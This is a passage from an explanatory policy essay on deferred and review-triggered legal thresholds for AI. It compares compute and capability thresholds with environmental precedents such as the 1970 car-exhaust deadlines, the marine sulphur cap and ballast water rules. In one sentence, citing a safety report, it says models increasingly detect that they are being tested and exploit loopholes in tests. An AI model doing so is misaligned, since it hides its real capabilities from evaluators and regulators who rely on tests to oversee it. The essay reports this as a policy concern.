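# Deferred and review-triggered thresholds for AI: setting a limit before it can be measured

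## What a deferred threshold is and why AI raises the question

A deferred threshold is a legal limit that lawmakers have proposed or adopted but does not yet bind anyone. It may take effect only after a date some years ahead, an official review, or both. American legislators have used such limits in environmental law since at least 1970, often setting ones that industry could not yet meet. Some AI rules and proposals now resemble them.

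Deferred thresholds are attractive for AI because lawmakers want to limit abilities that are hard to measure. Lawmakers largely agree on which abilities they fear. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, reports that the American state bills on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks with little human control. A limit on such abilities needs a test for them, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testing could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

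Some AI abilities have hardly any tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to compare models. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Researchers may have looked for these abilities with other kinds of test, but this gap means that legislators have no ready-made measure to adopt.

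Bengio and colleagues call the resulting position an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A deferred threshold could resolve this dilemma, though much depends on the drafting. Lawmakers write the limit now, so that firms have notice, and it binds once somebody has checked that it can work.

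### The parts of the device

Many of the environmental precedents are technology-forcing standards, which are legal limits set beyond what existing technology can meet in order to make firms develop better technology. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes its powers over new motor vehicles in similar terms, saying that Congress let it set performance levels that manufacturers cannot achieve immediately but that the agency can show, on today's information, to be achievable later. The usual alternative is a technology-based standard. The Center for Progressive Reform explains that regulators set this kind of standard by working out which controls an industry can manage, technically and economically, and fixing the limit at the most protective level those controls allow. For existing large sources of toxic air pollution, for instance, EPA must require at least the level that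 the top-performing 12 percent have already reached. Technology-forcing standards often come with a delay because the equipment needed to meet them may not exist yet, whereas a factory under a technology-based standard needs time to buy and install existing equipment.

The drafter of a deferred threshold has to settle a number, a date, and a review with a question for the reviewers to answer. Suppose a state limits a certain solvent in factory wastewater to 1 microgram per litre from 2035, and orders its environment agency to report by 2033 on whether factories can achieve that. Small differences in the wording of the question matter. "Has any laboratory done it?", "has a working factory done it?" and "can a typical factory afford it?" could produce three different answers from the same evidence.

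The agency itself, a minister or the legislature must then act on the answer. A review that only advises a divided legislature is much weaker than one that settles the matter. The last element is the default, which is what happens if the report arrives late, reaches no conclusion or never appears. If the limit takes effect anyway, the factories have a reason to hand over data and get the review finished. If the limit stays suspended until someone makes a favourable finding, inaction is enough to keep it from taking effect, and nobody has to win an argument against it.

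Drafters have put these parts together in four main forms:

- A fixed later date. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and its duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, note.
- A fixed date that a review may postpone. The American car-exhaust limits of 1970 are the classic case: the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) records that the date slipped, though manufacturers did introduce catalysts in 1975.
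- A reserved standard, which starts only after a favourable review. The US Coast Guard held back a stricter limit on living organisms in ships' ballast water until a review could find both that ships could meet it and that testers could verify it.
- A trigger with a longstop date. An invented example would be a duty to test AI models that starts six months after an agency approves a test method, and in 2030 even if the agency has approved none.

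### Whether firms can comply, and whether anyone can tell

The Coast Guard's reviewers had to answer two easily confused questions: whether the regulated party can meet the limit (compliance feasibility), and whether anyone can determine that it has done so accurately enough to enforce the limit (measurement feasibility).

In the solvent example, laboratories might be able to detect as little as 0.1 micrograms per litre while the best filter on sale leaves 5. Every factory would then be in breach, and an inspector could prove it. In the reverse case, a new filter should leave about 0.5 micrograms, judging by its performance on stronger solutions, but the best laboratory method has a detection limit of 3, meaning it cannot reliably tell smaller amounts from none. The factories probably comply, but nobody can show it, and a factory whose worn-out filter lets through 2 micrograms gets the same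 laboratory report as one whose filter works.

Deferring a limit is more likely to fix the first of these failures than the second. A strict limit that takes effect in 2035 creates a market for better filters, so a technology-forcing standard may produce the technology needed to comply. It does little to produce better tests, because no factory makes money from a test sensitive enough to catch its violations. Someone else, probably the state, has to pay for the laboratory work, and a statute that only postpones the limit doesn't provide that funding.

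With dangerous AI capabilities, the second failure looks like the greater worry. A developer can nearly always stay within a limit by holding a model back, even if that is expensive, but it may be unable to show reliably what the model can do. Outsiders are even less able to show this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists external verifiability, meaning whether parties other than the developer can take the measurement, among the criteria for choosing a threshold. It cites earlier AI policy in New York as evidence that letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them can lead to widespread noncompliance. The same list includes when a quantity becomes measurable. A duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns that the duty applies only once the model is already on sale.

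### Compute thresholds

Regulators have so far avoided much of this difficulty by using a quantity they can count, training compute, which is the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as one multiplication. FLOP is an amount of computation, unlike FLOP/s, which is the speed of hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week (604,800 seconds), one chip running at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU's threshold for the largest models, 10²⁵ FLOP, therefore corresponds to roughly 53,000 such chips running at full speed for a week.

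Policy papers often confuse total operations with operations per second. CSIS, for example, expands FLOPs as operations "per second". The difference matters because a regulator could set a threshold in either unit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions figures of 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. The cluster threshold would apply to people because of the machines they own, and the training threshold because of how they have used them.

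Training compute is used as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, for reasons Heim and Koessler set out step by step. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute have lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its data. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them, so their failures do more harm.

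Training compute is only loosely related to a model's abilities and the harm that follows from them. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, some abilities seem to arrive in jumps, and the harm that follows from an ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well prepared everyone else is. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", but they favour it as an initial filter because developers can estimate it before training begins and the companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the model's inner workings. A regulator would then assess the models caught by the filter using more precise measures before deciding what safeguards to require.

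Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that the filter catches the right models. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It improved on earlier models largely by reasoning before it answered, so its performance rose with the computing power used on each question (inference compute) as well as in training. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather place duties on large developers, identified for example by their annual research spending. Treating compute as only a first filter does not fully answer their objection, because a model that the filter misses never reaches the more careful second stage.

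### Capability thresholds and evaluations

A more direct approach is to set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, such as substantial help with making a weapon, at which extra safety measures become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) places capability thresholds between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, which specify what probability of a given level of harm would be too high. In aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a given sum in damage.

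Among the three kinds of threshold, the more relevant ones are harder to measure. Compute is easy to count but only distantly related to harm. Risk estimates address the harm itself, but Koessler and colleagues judge them still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

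To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, someone has to run an evaluation, which is one or more tests of how well the model performs a task. The evaluation may be a benchmark with fixed questions; red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for weaknesses; or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

How much a test result shows depends on how evaluators built the test. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, compare three evaluations of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, points the model to stretches of code in which the testers have planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success shows little because real attackers don't get such hints. BountyBench is closer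 to the conditions security experts work in, but evaluators must set up several interlocking systems to run it. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically stronger, but it appears to cost the most. They suggest starting with the cheapest test and moving to more expensive ones until evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate.

The minimum information that an evaluation must supply has been listed as an open research problem, and the law does not settle it. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that it avoids prescribing what would count as sufficient. There is a decent reason to leave this open, because a test method fixed in statute would soon be obsolete.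 But it means that a developer and a regulator can both read the same results in good faith and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Scope thresholds and performance standards

The difference between a performance standard and a scope threshold also affects how far the environmental cases apply to AI. A performance standard, such as the solvent limit, sets a result that the regulated party must achieve and leaves the means open, while a scope threshold only determines who or what a rule covers. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) lists the freedom to choose the means among the benefits of performance standards, and the forcing of new technology among the possible drawbacks.

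American law has clear examples of each, and Bommasani and colleagues mention both while discussing how to design thresholds for AI. Under one Clean Air Act programme, chemical plants and certain other facilities need a permit if they emit, or could emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Emitting more than that is legal with the permit. By contrast, a children's product is illegal if an accessible part contains more than 100 parts per million of lead.

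Most AI thresholds are of the permit kind. The AI Act allows a provider to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider then takes on further duties, including evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. Capability thresholds fit this category less neatly. Koessler and colleagues would let a developer proceed above the threshold if it has adequate safety measures. The threshold then determines which models need safeguards, while the requirement that they be "adequate" sets how well they must perform.

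Deferring an emission limit gives engineers time to work towards meeting it. A compute threshold doesn't call for that kind of progress, since a developer can estimate its own training compute before training starts. If a legislature defers the duties attached to the threshold, the remaining work is to decide what would count as a sufficient evaluation or an adequate safeguard. A review of the threshold figure alone would miss that work.

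## Deadlines set before the technology existed: American cars and marine fuel

The American car-exhaust limits of 1970 gave manufacturers about four years to reach pollution levels that hardly any car could then meet. Congress had already tried a gentler approach. Under a 1965 law, federal officials set limits that existing technology could meet, and in 1967 the cabinet secretary in charge complained to Congress that emission control had "tended to meander along". *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit ruling on how strictly EPA could enforce the deadline, adds that the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled.

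In December 1970 Congress itself wrote the cuts into law. Starting with 1975 models, new cars had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (largely unburnt fuel) than the 1970 rules allowed. For 1976 models, emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that form when nitrogen in the air burns inside a hot engine, had to fall 90 percent from 1971 levels. EPA turned the first two cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The nitrogen oxide limit came to 0.4 grams per mile. A car had to stay within its limits for 50,000 miles, which the law treated as its useful life.

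EPA had to prescribe the test procedure along with the limits, so carmakers knew from June 1971 how the agency would judge their new models. Checking cars already on the road was harder. The official procedure was slow and expensive, and in April 1973 EPA witnesses told senators that they had not yet found a quick test whose results matched its results closely enough, according to the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

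### The one-year suspension

Congress knew that the deadline might prove impossible, and it let carmakers ask EPA for a single year's suspension. The head of the agency could grant one only if he found all of the following:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The industry had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits.
- The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time.
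- Neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information had indicated that the technology was available.

The limits would take effect unless EPA made all four findings. The carmaker had to show that the technology to meet them was not available. The Academy could in effect block a suspension by finding that the technology existed, but a finding that it did not exist was not enough to secure one. EPA had only 60 days to decide each application, even though it was judging engines that nobody had yet put into production.

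Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused all five in May. His staff had data on 500 test vehicles, 384 run by car manufacturers and the rest by makers of emission controls. Only one had met both limits, and none had done so after 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus still ruled that the companies had not proved the technology unavailable, because his staff could predict that their cars would pass.

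### How EPA made its prediction

The prediction relied on the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system in which a metal catalyst helps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Converters lose efficiency with use. EPA therefore had to estimate how a car tested when fairly new would perform at the end of its 50,000 miles, and it used a simple formula:

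emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

An engine's emissions have more or less settled by 4,000 miles, so that was a reasonable starting point. EPA's staff then raised the companies' figures to allow for traces of lead in petrol, which damage the catalyst, and for prototypes with features that factories could not reproduce. They also lowered the figures because some companies had tuned their test cars to emit less nitrogen oxide than the 1975 rules required, which increased the other two pollutants. Finally, they assumed that each car would get one new catalyst during its life, which the companies had not tried in their tests.

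The result depended heavily on the deterioration factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, EPA calculated an average factor of 0.80, which implies that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles under EPA's factor, well within the limit, but 0.75 under the Academy's, nearly double the limit. EPA did not explain why Ford's converters would not deteriorate.

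General Motors had done little testing with the type of catalyst that EPA thought best, so the agency had no suitable General Motors car to use. It started with the emissions of General Motors cars without converters and calculated what the cars would emit with a converter that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested on their own cars. EPA based its forecast for the three big companies on one Ford, one Chrysler and this hypothetical General Motors car. The Academy had used 55 vehicles when it recommended an interim limit.

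### Why the court sent the refusal back

The carmakers argued that "available" technology had to exist when they applied for a suspension of the deadline. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in February 1973. Manufacturers needed about two years to prepare a new model for production, their own engineers admitted that development could continue during that time, and EPA could take the likely progress into account. Under the companies' reading, any firm could have won a suspension by showing that its work was unfinished, so the deadline would have put very little pressure on firms to develop the technology.

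The court also accepted that EPA could enforce the limits even if they reduced the range of cars on sale, as long as manufacturers could meet the general demand for new passenger cars. But EPA had made no finding on whether factories could switch production to the complying models fast enough to meet that demand, and a company with one clean engine design might be unable to build enough of those engines.

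The judges divided the burden of proof according to who held the information. The companies knew how their cars performed, so they had to produce the test results, and they had handed over all the results they had. EPA had devised the forecasting method, so it had to show that the method was reliable enough to outweigh test results that were nearly all failures, but it hadn't done so. It gave no margin of error for its forecast, although the Academy had estimated the uncertainty in the manufacturers' data alone at 20 to 30 percent in either direction. The Academy had also concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available, but said the larger companies might qualify if they could replace catalysts, average the emissions of their production cars and count on suitable fuel.

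How much evidence EPA needed depended on whether it would be worse to wrongly refuse a suspension or to wrongly grant one. George Allen, an EPA official on the panel that heard the applications, had argued for refusing when in doubt. He reasoned that EPA could still relax the limits if nobody managed to meet them, but could hardly take back a suspension once carmakers had relied on it.

The court concluded the opposite, mainly because relaxing the limits late would hurt the company that had tried hardest to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If both companies prepared for the 1975 limits and General Motors failed, EPA would probably loosen the rules to a level General Motors could meet, since the judges did not believe anyone would shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. Ford's cars would then perform worse because of their emission controls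 and have to compete with cars that had fewer of them, so a company that expected this would have been foolish to get ahead.

A mistaken suspension seemed likely to do less harm. Cars of the 1974 model year already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, and the Academy expected one more year at those levels to have little effect on total pollution. If cars meeting the new limits were expensive and unpleasant to drive, people might also keep their dirtier old ones for longer. This ranking of the two mistakes depends on the fact that exhaust pollution builds up from millions of small contributions, so one model year adds only a little. Allen's argument would be much stronger for a harm that could happen suddenly and could not be undone.

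The judges did not order a suspension, because EPA had never decided whether one was in the public interest or whether the companies had acted in good faith. They told the agency to reconsider within 60 days and suggested interim limits as a compromise. They also thought a firm deadline for 1976 would be easier to defend if companies could get relief in 1975. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but wrote that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge EPA's statistics. He would have required the agency to let others challenge its method before it decided, even if that took another 30 days.

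### Catalysts in 1975 and the limits by 1981

By the time Ruckelshaus issued his new decision, on 11 April 1973, his main concern was mass production. He believed that catalysts worked, but feared that if every manufacturer fitted them to every car in the same year, shortages of parts, inaccurate machining or faulty assembly might stop production lines across the country. He replaced the 1975 limits with two sets of interim limits. The California limits were strict enough to require catalysts on all new passenger cars sold there, about a tenth of the country's new car sales. Manufacturers could meet the national limits on most models without catalysts.

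California was a practical choice because it already had its own standards and the officials to enforce them, and Ford and General Motors had both said they could equip their Californian cars. Ruckelshaus required them to do so. The companies got another year nationally, but they had to spend part of it learning to build the device they would need when the year was over, whereas a plain postponement would have let them wait.

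The limits, in grams per mile, changed as follows:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim Californian limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 (1976 for nitrogen oxides) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Limits in force from 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

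The interim national limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about 83 percent below the emissions of an uncontrolled car. Most of the reduction therefore came on the original date, and later arguments were mostly about the last and most expensive part.

Catalysts also needed petrol with almost no lead, because lead ruins them. In December 1972 EPA had issued a rule to make such petrol generally available by July 1974. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* links the start of the American phase-out of leaded petrol to the requirement that cars with converters use unleaded fuel. Carmakers could not have met the limits alone, because oil companies and filling stations had to change as well.

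Congress at first resisted giving carmakers more time. On 17 December 1973, two months into the Arab oil embargo, the Senate voted 67 to 19 against delaying the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits from 1976 to 1978, according to LCV's *1973 Scorecard Vote* (1973). But Congress granted a shorter delay in 1974, and by early 1975 carmakers had received two reprieves, which moved those limits to 1977 and the nitrogen oxides limit to 1978. They were asking for another year but really wanted a five-year freeze, Constance Holden reported in a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975).

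Holden also described how poorly the industry had predicted its own abilities. In 1973 General Motors said that catalysts on its 1975 models were out of the question, but two years later it had them in 85 percent of its cars. The catalysts also saved fuel, because they cleaned the exhaust and so let engineers tune for efficiency engines they had previously detuned to reduce pollution. A review that relied on the company's testimony would have judged the deadline impossible, though the company was right that introducing catalysts nationally carried risks.

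Few people in 1970 had foreseen the cause of the next delay. In 1973, researchers found that catalysts turned the sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid, which came out of the exhaust pipe at street level. Russell Train, by then head of EPA, cited this danger when he gave carmakers another year in March 1975, though some of the agency's own researchers had begun to think the risk was exaggerated.

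In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule again. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models, six years late, with some room for waivers. The nitrogen oxide limit for 1981 was 1.0 grams, two and a half times the original figure. The National Academies date the three-way catalyst, which controls all three pollutants, to the same year. It works properly only when the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel. Too much air keeps the catalyst from breaking down nitrogen oxides, and too little leaves hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide behind, so the car needs an oxygen sensor to keep the mixture right. Neither the catalyst nor the sensor was ready for production in 1970.

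Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, studied the 1970 limits. Their success is hard to judge because every deadline slipped, yet manufacturers fitted catalysts to most new cars within five years of the law. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, report that pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 percent since federal standards began in 1967. That figure covers half a century of successive rules, so it cannot show what the first deadlines achieved. The timing of the catalysts is stronger evidence that the deadlines had an effect. Carmakers had no commercial reason to add an expensive part that buyers would not notice, and they added it in the first year in which the law would have barred many of their cars from sale without it.

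### The faulty test for nitrogen dioxide

The nitrogen oxide limit also ran into a measurement problem, this time in measuring the air rather than in testing cars. Congress had meant the exhaust limits to help bring the air in American cities up to health standards. In April 1971, EPA set the nitrogen dioxide standard at an annual average of 100 micrograms per cubic metre. EPA (1971) published a reference method for measuring each pollutant along with the standards, and readings taken by the nitrogen dioxide method suggested that 47 regions had too much of the gas. A 90 percent cut in emissions from cars seemed a reasonable response.

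The method was to bubble air through a liquid for 24 hours and measure how much nitrogen dioxide the liquid captured. No liquid captures all of the gas, so the laboratory corrected for the share that escaped. EPA assumed that this share was always the same, but the liquid captured a little over 70 percent of the gas at the lowest concentrations and just over 10 percent at the highest. The corrected readings were therefore too high where the air was fairly clean and too low where it was very dirty. EPA had tested the method in the field before adopting it but had not found the fault. State officials raised the alarm in 1972, while EPA was reviewing their plans for meeting the standard.

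EPA then compared several methods at about 200 sites. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus told the Senate Committee on Public Works that nitrogen dioxide was a significant problem in only two of the 47 regions, Los Angeles and Chicago, although his scientists wanted further study of Denver and Salt Lake City, where the methods disagreed. He said the 90 percent cut was not necessary at that time and asked Congress to replace it with a limit that EPA would set itself. Strict control of nitrogen oxides was also expensive, since it seemed to require a second catalyst and made cars burn more fuel.

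The fault could have undermined the health standard too, because EPA had based it mainly on a study of respiratory illness among schoolchildren in Chattanooga, Tennessee, that used the same method. By luck, another instrument had been running in Chattanooga for part of the same period, and the two gave similar readings at around 100 micrograms. EPA kept the standard, though one of its scientists warned that estimates of the children's exposure to short peaks could be wrong by a factor of two.

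The limit on cars was never fully restored. According to the Congressional Record, a senator proposed during a debate later in 1973 that the limit from 1977 be 2 grams per mile instead of the original 0.4, and said he understood that EPA had recommended this. Congress did not settle on 1.0 grams until 1977. Yet in 1975, Holden had reported that new studies were persuading some researchers that nitrogen oxides were more dangerous than they had thought.

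EPA could still enforce the car limit, since it could still measure exhaust emissions. But the bad readings damaged the case for such a strict limit at a time when the industry was already pressing for relief. Checking whether manufacturers can comply, as reviews usually do, would not have uncovered the fault. Finding it required rechecking the measurements that had led legislators to conclude they needed the limit.

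Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA* points out that Congress itself set the nitrogen oxide limits for new cars during the first 20 years of federal regulation. This prevented a timid agency from choosing weaker limits, but correcting a mistake required a new law, and each new law gave the industry a chance to ask for more time.

### The sulphur cap on marine fuel

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, handled a later deadline with much less trouble. Ships traditionally burn heavy fuel oil, which is high in sulphur and pollutes the air with sulphur oxides. Governments limit the sulphur in ships' fuel through MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Regulation 14 of its Annex VI lowered the maximum sulphur content from 3.50 percent to 0.50 percent by mass on 1 January 2020.

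Refiners already knew how to make such fuel. A sulphur limit of 0.10 percent applied in "emission control areas" off North America and northern Europe, according to AOG Digital's *Carriage Ban Adopted to Implement Sulphur 2020 Limit*. Governments added the North-East Atlantic in 2026, according to IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*. But it was unclear whether refineries could make enough of the fuel for the world's fleet.

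The review dealt almost entirely with that doubt. In its 2016 resolution on the starting date, IMO recalled that regulation 14 required a review, by 2018, of whether enough complying fuel would be available. The limit would begin in 2020 unless governments decided that ships could not comply, in which case it would take effect on 1 January 2025. The treaty offered no other date, so opponents could delay the limit by five years at most.

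Governments had two conflicting forecasts. The official study, led by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, concluded that refineries could supply enough fuel in 2020. A study by the consultancies EnSys and Navigistics, prepared for shipping and oil industry bodies, concluded that refineries would not have enough capacity to remove the sulphur. Both forecasts relied on assumptions about how refiners would behave, which depended partly on the governments' decision. A refiner had a much better reason to invest in low-sulphur fuel if it knew that ships would have to buy it in 2020 than if the date might move to 2025.

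In October 2016 governments confirmed the 2020 date, well before the review was due. This gave refiners and shipowners more than three years to prepare. American carmakers had received their final answer on the 1975 limits in April 1973, only about a year before the first of those cars went into production.

The remaining work was mostly about enforcement, which IMO leaves to the country where a ship is registered and the countries whose ports it visits. An inspector in port can sample a ship's fuel tank but cannot easily find out what the ship burned at sea. In October 2018 governments agreed to prohibit ships without exhaust-cleaning equipment from carrying non-complying fuel for their own use, which meant an inspector needed to prove only that the fuel was on board.

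A ship that could not find the right fuel had to report this on a standard form, which the Palau Ship Registry, for example, told its ships to submit. The form let operators explain their difficulty without delaying the limit for everyone else. Ships filed only a few dozen such reports in 2020, and the general shortage predicted by the EnSys study did not occur. However, the pandemic reduced demand for fuel that year, which made the refineries' task easier than either study had forecast.

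The amended rules for checking fuel samples took effect 27 months after the limit. Two competent laboratories can get slightly different results from the same fuel, so inspectors need a common rule for deciding whether a sample that measures 0.51 or 0.52 percent fails. Governments adopted an amended procedure in November 2020, but it did not enter into force until 1 April 2022, according to MPA Singapore (2021). IBIA, the trade association for suppliers of marine fuel, urged governments to apply it early so that they would all judge samples the same way. The delay left some borderline results open to dispute, but inspectors could still recognise a tank of the old 3.50 percent fuel, which contained seven times the permitted amount of sulphur.

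## The US Coast Guard's postponed ballast water standard

An empty cargo ship floats too high to handle safely, so the crew pumps harbour water into tanks to weigh it down, then pumps the water out when the ship next loads. The water carries whatever was living in the harbour, including plankton, larvae and bacteria. Most of these organisms die during the voyage or soon after, but a few species have settled in new places and done great damage. Zebra mussels, which probably reached the Great Lakes in ballast water in the 1980s, clog the intake pipes of power stations and waterworks. The main argument for a very low limit is that a species, unlike a chemical pollutant, can multiply after it arrives.

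American law requires the Coast Guard to keep such species out as far as practicable. The Coast Guard first made ships exchange their harbour water for ocean water mid-voyage. Estimates of the share of organisms this removed ranged from 50 to 99 percent, and a tank that started with many organisms could still hold many afterwards. The Coast Guard therefore decided to limit the number of living organisms in the water a ship discharges.

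### The two limits proposed in 2009

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Standards for Living Organisms in Ships' Ballast Water Discharged in U.S. Waters* (2009) contained two sets of limits. The first matched a standard that the IMO adopted in 2004, and the second was up to 1,000 times stricter.

| | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms larger than 50 micrometres | under 10 per cubic metre | under 0.01 per cubic metre |
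| Organisms of 10 to 50 micrometres | under 10 per millilitre | under 0.01 per millilitre |
| All bacteria | no limit | under 10 per millilitre |
| Viruses | no limit | under 100 per millilitre |
| *E. coli* (colonies) | under 250 per 100 millilitres | under 126 per 100 millilitres |

The factor of 1,000 applies only to the two larger sizes of organism. The limit for *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates sewage, fell by about half.

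The U.S. Coast Guard meant the second standard to force technology, expecting that a strict limit with compliance dates would encourage manufacturers to develop better treatment systems. These systems typically filter the water and then kill the remaining organisms with ultraviolet light or chlorine. Ships built from 2016 would have to comply on delivery, and older ships when they next went into dry dock. Owners who had already installed equipment for the first standard could use it for five years before having to replace it. This addressed the D.C. Circuit's concern in the car case that the company that moved first stood to lose most if the rules changed.

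The Coast Guard admitted that no test could yet show that a system met the second standard. It planned to publish a review in early 2013, three years before the first deadline, of whether ships could comply and whether testers could verify that they had. If the reviewers found part of the standard impracticable, the Coast Guard would postpone that part and hold another review within two years. Any postponement would have to go through the formal, public procedure for changing a regulation.

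### How the 2012 rule changed the default

The proposal drew 662 letters. Many writers complained that they could not comment properly on the second standard because the Coast Guard had not worked out its costs and benefits. The modelling behind the proposal covered limits down to 0.1 large organisms per cubic metre, ten times looser than the second standard. In one scenario, even that limit removed practically all the modelled risk of invasion. The Coast Guard acknowledged that scientists poorly understood how the chance of an invasion depends on the number of organisms released. It therefore had no estimate of how much protection tightening the limit another tenfold would add.

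In March 2012 the U.S. Coast Guard (2012) adopted the first standard and left out the second. It wanted more time to study whether a stricter limit was practicable, collect data for different types of ship and produce the missing economic and environmental analysis. It reserved a place for the stricter standard in the regulations to show that it still intended to issue one. It also required itself to complete and publish a review by 1 January 2016.

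The 2012 rule reserved a place for the strict limit, but this bound nobody. If the review was favourable, the Coast Guard only had to "schedule a rulemaking", which meant starting to write another rule. The 2009 plan would have brought in the strict limit in 2016 unless officials moved the date, whereas under the 2012 rule it would never take effect unless they wrote that further rule. Manufacturers also lost the number and date they might have designed for, and a system that did much better than the first standard now had no obvious market among ships that only had to meet that standard.

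For any standard stricter than the one in force, the review had to determine whether ships could practicably use technology that met it, in whole or in part, and whether testers could practicably use methods that measured compliance accurately. The Coast Guard listed ten factors for the reviewers to consider. Most concerned the equipment: how well it worked, whether it worked aboard a ship, whether it suited the ship's design, how safe it was, how it affected the environment, and what it cost the owner and the wider economy. Another was the availability, accuracy, precision and cost of methods for measuring organisms. The last two were EPA's permit requirements for ships and anything else the Coast Guard thought relevant.

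### The Science Advisory Board's findings

By then the Coast Guard had strong evidence that measurement would be a problem. EPA had asked its Science Advisory Board, a body of outside scientists, how well the available treatment systems worked. Meyer (2011) chaired the panel that examined the question and reported its findings in *Efficacy of Ballast Water Treatment Systems*. The panel identified 51 systems, existing or in development, but had detailed and credible data for only 15. Nine of those, which used five different combinations of methods, reduced organisms enough to meet the first standard.

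The panel concluded that none of the systems could meet a standard 100 or 1,000 times stricter, even with reasonable modifications. It thought that manufacturers would have to design wholly new systems. It also found that existing test methods could not verify any standard stricter than the first, and that verifying one 100 or 1,000 times stricter was impracticable.

The panel could rule out compliance with a limit that nobody could measure because a small sample can show failure much more easily than success. Suppose a tester examines one cubic metre of treated water and finds a single large organism alive. If the water met the limit of 0.01 per cubic metre, that would happen in only about one test in a hundred, so the system has very probably failed. If the tester finds nothing, the water might meet the limit, or it might contain 50 times the limit, since a sample of that size from such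 water would still contain none about 61 percent of the time.

### How much water a tester has to examine

The volume needed to prove compliance follows from a short calculation. Let *c* be the limit, in organisms per cubic metre, and *V* the volume examined. Water exactly at the limit contains *cV* organisms in that volume on average. If the organisms are scattered at random, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare things, and the chance of finding none is

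P(none) = e^(−cV)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the concentration is below *c*, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent. That requires *cV* to be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, so

V ≈ 3/c

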